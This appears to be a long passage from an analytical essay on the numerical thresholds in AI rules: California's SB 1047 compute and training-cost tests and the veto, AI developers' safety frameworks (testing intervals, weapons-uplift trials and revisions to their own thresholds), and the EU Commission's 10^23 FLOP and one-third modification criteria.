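cost = price per chip-hour × operations ÷ (3,600 × chip's top speed × utilisation)

In March 2024, Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $104 million, based on an H100's 8-bit speed of about 2,000 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. The other $35 million was an allowance for bugs and failed runs. He also priced the run on A100s at $0.80 per chip-hour and 60% utilisation, which came to $119 million before any such allowance.

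In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100's top speed is 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation it performs 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour, and less than $100 million if the price is below about $1.42 an hour.

The same amount of training could therefore cost $69 million, $119 million or $140 million in the same month, depending on the chip and number format. SB 1047 would have covered the training on A100s, or on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but not on H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. A developer using H100s for slightly more than 10^26 operations could have avoided coverage by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, without making the model any less capable.

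### Which test decides coverage

A model had to pass both tests, so whichever was harder to reach decided whether the bill applied. With H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the answer depends on the price:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $211 million | 4.7 × 10^25 | compute |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 | compute |
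| $1.42 | $100 million | 10^26 | both |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | cost |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 | cost |

If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, the rate Heim and Koessler reported, the price of an H100 falls from $2 an hour to $1.42 in about a year, at which point 10^26 operations cost $100 million. After that, the 10^26 figure has no effect, and the threshold is whatever $100 million buys, which would be 2 × 10^26 operations two years later and 4 × 10^26 after four years. The bill also raised the dollar figure with inflation from 2026, which would have pushed the threshold up a little faster. New chips could have made the 10^26 figure irrelevant sooner, since a B200 does more than twice the work of an H100. On B200s, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million at any price below about $3.25 an hour.

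The bill's supporters noticed this at once. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, wrote that the 10^26 requirement was effectively "dead" and that a law that had strengthened over time would now weaken. He expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024.

This effect can be measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, the effective compute of the best model below a fixed 10^26 threshold multiplies by about 2.5 each year, or 16 over three years. Once the cost test decides which models are covered, the effective compute of the best uncovered model multiplies by about 3.6 each year, or 45 over three years. The performance test that Wiener removed would have kept it roughly constant.

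Even so, the bill would not necessarily have covered fewer models each year. The compute used for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, much faster than prices were falling, so the largest runs would still have exceeded the threshold. thezvi conceded that the change might not matter much in practice for this reason. The exempted models would have been some way behind the frontier, trained by companies that could match an earlier, regulated model for less money.

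The bill covered no known model on the day the cost test appeared. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's compute threshold as roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. This overstated the gap, since the middle estimate for GPT-4 was a fifth of the threshold. The computing for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released the following month, would have cost about $53 million at $2 per GPU-hour in 16-bit arithmetic, which was also below the $100 million trigger.

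### An average price assessed by the developer

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), based the cost on the average market price of cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The developer had to estimate this price without a named index, and the definition did not say whether the average should cover all chips or only the kind used, or whether it should include discounts for large customers. Clark's $2 assumed such a discount, so an average across all customers would probably have been higher.

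Using market prices meant that a company that owned its chips would be treated like one that rented them, and nobody would need to examine what either had paid. Fixing the price at the start of training also let a developer work out in advance whether it was covered, which was necessary because some duties applied before training began.

Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that nobody had settled what a training cost includes. He asked about datasets, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback and the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. The bill's wording resolves some of these questions, because it counts the market cost of computing power, which excludes salaries and payments for data, and has a separate test for fine-tuning. It is less clear whether earlier and failed runs count. The bill refers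 to the computing used to train the model, which could mean the successful run alone or everything that led up to it. Clark's estimate for H100s is $69 million under the first reading and $104 million under the second, so the bill would apply only under the second.

The training-cost figure would have been far below what a company spends in total to produce a model trained with 10^26 operations, which The Future Society had put at €2.0 billion. Anyone who read "$100 million to train" as a company's total budget would have thought the bill reached much smaller developers than it did.

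The developer also had two reasons to choose a low price. A low enough estimate would have kept the model outside the bill. For a covered model, the maximum fine depended on a similar calculation. Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, gives it as 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so the developer of a model that barely qualified would have risked fines of up to $10 million and then $30 million. The word "reasonably" gave a court some power to reject an estimate that was too low, but only after a dispute had begun.

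In their *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, opponents organised by the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that falling prices could also leave one company regulated forever for training a model above the threshold, while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later faced no regulation. That is correct, but if prices halve every two years, they fall only 16% in six months. The problem would then affect models that cost the first company between $100 million and about $119 million to train. With a two-year delay, it would affect models that originally cost up to $200 million.

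The coalition also feared that regulators would investigate companies' finances to find hidden covered models. Calculating cost from market prices makes this less likely, since a regulator would mainly need to know the number and type of chips and how long they ran. The regulator could check the operation count from much the same records, so the cost test added little information.

### Fine-tuned models

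Under the first versions, a developer could be held responsible for a modified copy of its model no matter how much training someone else had added. The 25% rule of 5 June limited this. Two weeks later the Assembly committee proposed replacing it with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. It gave no reason for that value, which is 30% of 10^26 and may be the old percentage converted into a round number. For a model at the 10^26 line, the two rules are almost the same. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the old rule would have passed responsibility to the fine-tuner at 2.5 × 10^26 operations, while the new one did so at 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original compute.

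The committee doubted the figure. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that training data. A developer would have had to guarantee the safety of its model against modifications using nearly a third of the model's original compute, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". Its remedy was to let a regulator revise the number later.

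Andreessen Horowitz objected in its August letter that the bill set no cost threshold for fine-tuning, which was true at the time. The firm also said that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. This was irrelevant because that figure applied to fine-tuning a covered model, not to a model's original training, and no covered model existed yet.

Later that month the legislature added the $10 million minimum. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, credits Anthropic with many of the amendments made at that stage. At 2024 prices the new minimum had no effect on who was covered. In 16-bit arithmetic on H100s, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, and the hourly price would have had to fall to about $0.47 before the minimum made a difference. Its immediate use was to reassure people making small modifications. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*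 says that someone who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of compute has no obligations.

The amendment also seems to have introduced a drafting error. The final text made the original developer responsible for "derivatives" of its model, but it defined a fine-tuned derivative as one that used up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, that definition excludes a copy fine-tuned for $50,000. Such cheap modifications were the committee's main worry, and thezvi's guide assumed that the original developer would still be responsible for them. A court might have read the definition to include them, as its supporters did, despite the wording.

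### What the agency could change

From 2027, a state agency could have revised both compute figures every year. The Assembly committee wanted the agency to be able to lower the threshold if models trained with 10^25 operations became capable of catastrophic harm, and to raise it if models at 10^26 operations turned out to be harmless, so that regulators would not spend time on them.

Only the legislature could change the dollar figures, apart from the automatic adjustment for inflation. The committee did not directly explain why, but it cited the fixed $100 million as its first piece of evidence that the bill was "not onerous". The likely reason is that startups could rely more on a threshold that no regulator could lower. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the agency would have unchecked discretion to bring startups under the law. The complaint was wrong about new models, because the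 agency could not change the $100 million figure, but it was fair about fine-tuned models until the August amendment.

The fixed dollar figure left the agency little power to lower the compute threshold. At $2 an hour, a model trained with 10^25 operations would have cost about $14 million, so the agency could not have covered it however dangerous it proved to be. The agency could have lowered the effective threshold only to 7.1 × 10^25 at that price, and not at all below $1.42 an hour. thezvi's guide likewise concluded that by 2027 the agency would in practice be able only to raise the thresholds. The committee noted that the legislature might have to revise the dollar figure if 10^26 operations became cheap and such models proved dangerous. It did not mention that the dollar figure already excluded its own example of a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations.

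### The $500 million in damage

The bill used another dollar figure to define the "critical harms" that developers had to guard against. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The June amendments added mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million in the last two cases.

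Neither committee's analysis gives a reason for $500 million, and Wiener's letters don't either. The figure was in the bill by March and stayed in every later version, with an inflation adjustment from 2026. It is large enough to exclude ordinary fraud and most software failures, which may be all the drafters wanted.

A developer would have found the $500 million damage threshold harder to apply than the $100 million training-cost trigger. It could count chip-hours, but to judge whether a model might cause that much damage, it would have had to imagine an attack and estimate the losses. The bill also left room for argument about which attacks to add together, since a "series of cyberattacks" could reach the figure even if no single attack did. Precision mattered less for this figure, though, because it did not determine which companies had to run tests. California's later SB 53 set the threshold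 for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### The veto

The final bill passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the central question as whether to regulate models by their cost and compute or by their actual risks. He thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, while ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He accepted the need for safety rules before a catastrophe, and even for rules that applied only in California,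 but wanted them based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

Wiener had answered part of this in August, when he wrote to a critic in Congress that the largest models had the greatest potential for both benefit and harm, and that California's legislature rarely expects one bill to solve a whole problem (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). After the veto, Legal Dive quoted his complaint that developers of such powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued against regulating uses instead, because if a developer builds an unsafe system, the state has no way to make users obey restrictions on what they do with it.

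The supporters had the better argument about the veto itself. A danger from small models is a reason to add rules for them, not to leave large ones without any. The bill also used size to decide which developers had to test their models, and the tests were supposed to reveal the actual risk, so it did not treat every expensive model as dangerous.

Newsom's objection to the definition was stronger. The clearest examples of small, specialised models with dangerous uses were biological ones, and SB 1047 had not copied the executive order's lower threshold for them. To reassure startups, Wiener had also deleted the performance test, the only part of the definition that could have covered a capable model trained with less compute. This left the bill more open to the objection Newsom later gave for vetoing it.

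Later events strengthened that objection, though not quite in the way Newsom described. Most of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan described are neither small nor specialised, yet SB 1047's final definition would not have covered them, regardless of the price of computing, unless the agency had lowered the compute threshold. The deleted performance test would very probably have covered them. In SB 53, California's legislators replaced the training-cost test with one based on the developer's annual revenue.

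## Testing intervals and weapons-uplift levels in developer frameworks

By the time Governor Newsom called for rules based on actual risks, AI companies had been writing such rules for themselves for a year. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the US executive order. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Twelve companies had published such rules by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

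These frameworks are voluntary, and most work the same way. A developer names a capability threshold, which is an ability too dangerous to release without protection, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer then tests its models for that ability. If a model has or may have it, the developer adds safeguards such as filters on dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model's weights.

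Developer frameworks contain three kinds of numbers: how much a model may improve before the next test, what test result counts as crossing the threshold, and how much harm the threshold is meant to prevent. The companies were most precise about the first, the testing interval, which is the least informative about danger.

### How far a model may grow between tests

Serious tests take a long time, and a model can cross a threshold during training before anyone checks. All three companies therefore tied testing to effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. Anthropic (2023) planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss. On the 2020 scaling curve, a fourfold increase in compute lowers loss by only about 7%, so loss has to be measured fairly accurately.

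Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required a test after any increase of more than twofold, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

| Framework | Growth in effective compute between tests | Time limit | Safety buffer | Time for that growth at the industry's pace |
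|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6 times | about 7 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | none fixed | none fixed | about 4 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning | 6 times | about 9 months |

The last column assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms double its effect every nine months. Together, these increase effective compute about tenfold a year. At that pace, the three-month limit would usually have required a test before the compute limit did.

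The buffer is the gap between the amount of effective compute at which a test should give a warning and the amount at which a model becomes dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 units, a sixfold buffer means designing the test to give a warning at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units would trigger no warning. Anthropic's rule would require the next test by 39.6 units, which still leaves room before 60. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely while the tests ran. Google DeepMind's rule would allow the next test to wait until 59.4 units, which leaves almost no room unless the warning comes earlier than the framework required.

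That explains why six should be larger than four, but not why Anthropic chose either number. OpenAI wanted to catch "any non-trivial capability change" but didn't explain why that meant a twofold interval. Google DeepMind came closest to explaining what its number means in practice, with a rough estimate that six times the effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The estimate makes sense if developers increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, because compute then grows with the square of model size, and the square root of six is 2.45. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's fourfold interval corresponds to a doubling in size, which would be a natural point to test, but Anthropic didn't give that as a reason.

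A multiple also needs a baseline. Suppose the danger level is again 60 units, and a developer tests a model at 9 units and finds no warning signs. Its next two models use 27 and 81 units. Each is three times its predecessor, so a developer who compares each model only with the last one never reaches a fourfold step and never has to test, even though the final model is nine times the tested one and past the danger level. Counting from the last *tested* model would require a test at 36 units. Anthropic's phrase, "every 4x jump", most naturally means this cumulative count, but the policy didn't specify the baseline. The three-month limit would still have required a test in time unless both models appeared very quickly.

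### Why the multiples disappeared

Anthropic kept the fourfold interval in its October 2024 revision but lengthened the time limit from three months to six. It explained in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the shorter limit had made teams test more often but less well. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from both lapses to be minimal.

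The revision dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how far a model was from a threshold. This reason is convincing, but it applied equally in September 2023. Nobody could have shown then that a given test provided a sixfold margin of warning, so the buffer was a goal.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind now uses a multiple of compute to schedule tests. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another if it is materially more capable than the last fully assessed version and the increase could undermine the case for its safety. This solves the baseline problem,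 because small improvements since the last full assessment are counted together. It also replaces a number, which outsiders could in principle check, with the company's own judgement of what counts as material.

### What result counts as crossing

The early frameworks set few numerical cutoffs for test results. Anthropic set one for autonomy. A model crossed the threshold if it succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. A year later, Anthropic decided that abilities at that level didn't justify the stronger safeguards and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" for further testing. It admitted that it had set the original threshold to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were.

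OpenAI published a sample scorecard with placeholders instead of percentages. In one sample entry, biologists with doctorates did no better at a weapons-related writing task with a search engine and GPT than with a search engine alone ("X% vs X%"). OpenAI called its risk levels speculative and expected to refine them. Google DeepMind promised tests with a specific "pass" condition but didn't publish one.

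The comparison in OpenAI's scorecard is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model than without it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* places such trials among the more demanding methods. A developer can start by checking whether a new model scores below an older one it already considers safe. If not, it can test for particular bottlenecks, such as laboratory skills that experts think amateurs lack. Simulating a large part of an attack, with and without the model, gives more direct evidence but takes much longer.

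Anthropic ran an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and another could also use Claude without its usual safeguards. Graders gave the plans written with Claude's help scores about 2.5 times as high on average. Anthropic's stated level of concern was 5 times. It took that figure from its own modelling of how an attack might happen, not from any law or outside standard.

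A ratio of scores makes an awkward threshold. An uplift of 2.5 could mean a rise from 10% to 25%, which still leaves a useless plan, or from 40% to 100%. If 100% is the highest possible score and the control group averages more than 20%, even a model that made every plan perfect would fall short of an uplift of 5.

Trials that take up days of people's time tend to be small, which adds a lot of uncertainty to their results. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people without a model average 20%, ten people with one average 50%, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The measured uplift is 2.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.1. Forty people in each group would narrow it to between 1.9 and 3.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because uplift is calculated by dividing by that group's low average. Even a precise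 result would only show that people wrote better plans, not that they could carry them out.

Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards even though an uplift of 2.5 is only half of 5. The October 2024 revision of its framework required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer make that case for weapons, though it didn't claim that Claude had definitely crossed the threshold. The 5 was therefore one piece of evidence in the decision, unlike the EU's 10^25, where a developer just below the number escapes the presumption.

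OpenAI reasoned similarly about hacking in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" capabilities, the highest level in its framework. This approach is sensible when tests are imprecise, but it makes the published threshold less informative, because an outsider who knows the threshold and the test result still can't predict what the company will do.

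### The harm behind the levels

The companies described their weapons thresholds in similar words:

| Framework | Whom the model would help | What they could do with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | mainly attackers without a state's resources | cause a catastrophe substantially more easily than with search engines and textbooks |
| OpenAI, 2023 ("high") | anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course | create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat |
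| Google DeepMind, 2024 | non-experts | develop known biological threats, with more ability to cause severe harm |
| Anthropic, 2026 | people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |

OpenAI's "high" level also covered a model that let an expert develop a new kind of threat, and Google DeepMind had a separate level for experts. These definitions rely mainly on words like "significantly" and "meaningfully", and none of the three frameworks originally gave a ratio for them.

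The harm figures are larger and rounder. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. OpenAI also used hundreds of billions of dollars, or severe harm to "many individuals", and associated its "critical" weapons level with millions of deaths. Google DeepMind gave no figure in 2024. California's SB 1047 defined critical harm from a cyberattack as $500 million in damage, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's dollar figures were several hundred times higher.

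None of the three frameworks shows how to calculate a level of uplift from the harm figure. Such a calculation would need an estimate of how likely an attack is without AI, which nobody knows well. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed defining thresholds by absolute risk instead, and gave the example of a 0.01-percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. The uplift that such a limit allows depends on the chance of a catastrophe without AI. Suppose uplift multiplies that chance directly. If the chance is 0.1%, a fivefold uplift adds 0.4 percentage points, 40 times the example limit, and the largest acceptable uplift is 1.1-fold. If the chance is only 0.0025%, a fivefold uplift adds exactly 0.01 percentage points and just meets the limit.

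Raman and colleagues argued that tests of capability don't replace estimates of risk, and can hide a decision about how much risk to tolerate. They wanted wide safety margins and a say for people outside the companies. As they acknowledged, the risk of rare catastrophes is very hard to estimate, and the result may be a broad range instead of a single number. That difficulty is a fair reason to use capability thresholds for now, but not to leave the tolerated risk unstated.

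Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured added risk against search engines and textbooks, and left out other companies' models to avoid a "race to the bottom". If the comparison group could use a rival's chatbot, every new model would show little uplift, even as all of them became more dangerous. Anthropic's current threshold for new kinds of weapon handles this by fixing the comparison at the best AI models of 2023.

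### Companies that move their own lines

Critics objected to the levels from the start. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds in the final version, and another post there was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. The more lasting complaint is that companies can change the thresholds meant to restrain them.

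In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version limited the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with "high" capabilities if safeguards brought the risk down to "medium". Fortune (2025) therefore overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". Fortune also reported a more significant change, that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the update as a sharper focus with "stronger requirements" for reducing risk.

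The same revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracked. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing and pointed to the old "critical" level, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such an ability seems capable of causing severe harm, though OpenAI had a better case for leaving ordinary political persuasion to its terms of service.

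On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it first had to apply its stronger security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing the weights would hardly affect that threat. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic will struggle to show that the deadline played no part, because it revised the requirement just before it took effect.

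The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, without unconditionally promising to follow the recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

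That reply has merit, but competition was just as foreseeable when Anthropic made the original promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies, lists among the original goals "forcing functions" that would make companies work urgently on safeguards. A deadline creates much less urgency if the company can relax it when the work isn't finished. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company would not keep.

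Some revisions have made the frameworks stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which require a proportionate response to significant risks below its main thresholds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary, notes that the update also raised the security standard for misuse risks. The frameworks have therefore not steadily weakened, but in each case the company decided whether to tighten or loosen its own.

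### The frameworks in December 2026

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capability. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit new Californian and European rules, and called the older framework the "foundation" of its approach.

Google DeepMind's version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, uses "alert thresholds" that should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar provision for tests that proved too cautious, but required Anthropic to update the public document before training continued. Google DeepMind may also consider what other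 public models can already do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a comparison Anthropic had tried to exclude.

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, whatever competitors do. A second weapons threshold, reworded in May 2026, covers models that could replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose skills are needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The concern is a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs from leading programmes. The policy no longer defines catastrophe in general by a number of deaths or dollars, but for this threshold it specifies weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

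## The EU's 10^23 FLOP and one-third lines of 2025

A company can leave its own thresholds to its own judgement, but outsiders have to be able to work out whether a law applies to them. The EU's AI Act presumed systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, but it gave developers no figure for when a model counts as general-purpose, or for when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the "provider" of the result and takes on a provider's duties.

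These gaps became urgent as 2 August 2025 approached. From that date, providers of new general-purpose models had to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. On 18 July, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) filled both gaps with numbers. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026.

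### From a billion parameters to 10^23

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Recital 98 comes closest to giving a number. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The Commission turned the two conditions into one by using training compute, which for most language models is about six times parameters times tokens. With the parameters fixed at one billion, the result depends entirely on the tokens:

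6 × 10^9 parameters × 16.7 trillion tokens ≈ 10^23 FLOP

Training the same model on a tenth of the data would take 10^22 FLOP. Training it with as little data per parameter as Chinchilla had would take only about 10^20. The threshold could therefore vary by three orders of magnitude, depending on how much data counts as "large".

To settle it, the Commission looked at what developers were actually doing. An annex estimates the compute for eight widely used models of very roughly a billion parameters, without naming them:

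| Model | Parameters | Training data or chip time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 A100 hours | about 10^23 |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
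| G | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H | 1 billion | 370,000 H100 hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The median is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so 10^23 is the nearest power of ten. The estimate for Model H looks too high. By the usual formula, a billion-parameter model would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as for any other model in the table. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation, and the real figure may have been far lower. Leaving Model H out hardly changes the median.

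The line doesn't quite match the recital it came from. Model C is above the line with 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital's minimum. Model A has nearly four times that minimum but is below the line, which implies that the 3.3 trillion tokens it was trained on no longer counted as a large amount of data in 2025.

### Why the figure rose tenfold

In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed 10^22 FLOP. It used the same method, but with a sample of only four models, ranging from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The geometric mean of these values, a sensible average for numbers this spread out, is 2.7 × 10^22, and the nearest power of ten is 10^22.

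The Commission explained the increase in a footnote to the final guidelines. It considered several of the reference models unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover because they came from non-commercial groups, such as academics, who trained them only for research. The final list omits the two models with the least compute. The geometric mean of the other two is 9.5 × 10^22, which rounds to 10^23, so the exclusion alone was enough to produce the new figure without the six models the Commission added.

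The exclusion has some legal basis, because the Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. But the number is supposed to indicate how general a model is, and that doesn't depend on who trained it. The footnote is instead about whom the Commission wanted to regulate. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^22 FLOP costs only about $7,000, so raising the threshold tenfold spared many small developers.

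The number also lost some legal force. The draft presumed that a text or image model above the line was general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary, while the final version calls the test an "indicative criterion". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version no longer mentions presumptions.

### What the model must be able to generate

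A compute threshold alone would have covered many specialised models, so the Commission added a condition on output. A model above 10^23 FLOP meets the criterion only if it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It accepted that image and video models have a narrower range but considered them flexible enough to qualify.

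A model that meets both conditions can still fall outside the rule if it does only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models that transcribe speech, read text aloud or compose songs with lyrics meet both conditions, but the Commission would exclude them if they can do nothing else. Models for playing chess or predicting the weather fail the output condition. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can also count as general-purpose.

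One of the Commission's examples doesn't fit its final criterion. The Commission says a model for sharpening low-resolution images meets the criterion because it generates images, but excludes it as too narrow. The final criterion requires a model to generate images from text, and this one starts from another image. The reasoning fits the April draft, which covered all image generators, and was probably left in by accident. The Commission also dropped a draft example in which a model trained only on computer code could be excluded as too narrow, and it now treats code as a kind of text.

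Because the threshold has so many exceptions, developers can mainly use it to decide when to check whether their model is general. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring generality directly, by scoring a model in four areas, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combining the scores. This is closer to the Act's definition than a compute threshold is. However, in April 2025 the AI Office considered benchmarks too immature for this purpose, and it wanted a test that small developers could apply easily. The final guidelines leave open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

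### One third of the original model's compute

Recital 97 says that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify how much modification that takes. If every fine-tuned copy counted as a new model, thousands of small firms would become providers. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This criterion applies only to outsiders. If the original developer trains the model further, it remains the same model regardless of how much compute that takes.

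A new provider's duties, such as documenting the changes and summarising the added data, normally cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

The April draft set fixed lines at a third of the legal thresholds, rather than a third of the original model's compute. The lines were about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. Orrick's comparison omits the later change from fixed lines to a relative one. The Commission made that change because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on an extra 500 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 500 million parameters and 1.5 × 10^23 for one with 50 billion. Under the draft, only whoever modified the larger model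 would have become a provider, although both modifications used the same amount of data.

California's legislators had gone the other way with SB 1047 a year earlier, from a relative line to a fixed one.

A relative line works only if the modifier can find out or estimate the original total, which many developers keep secret. Where that is impossible, the Commission falls back on the draft's method:

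| Original model's training compute | Line if the modifier knows it | Line if the modifier can't know it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

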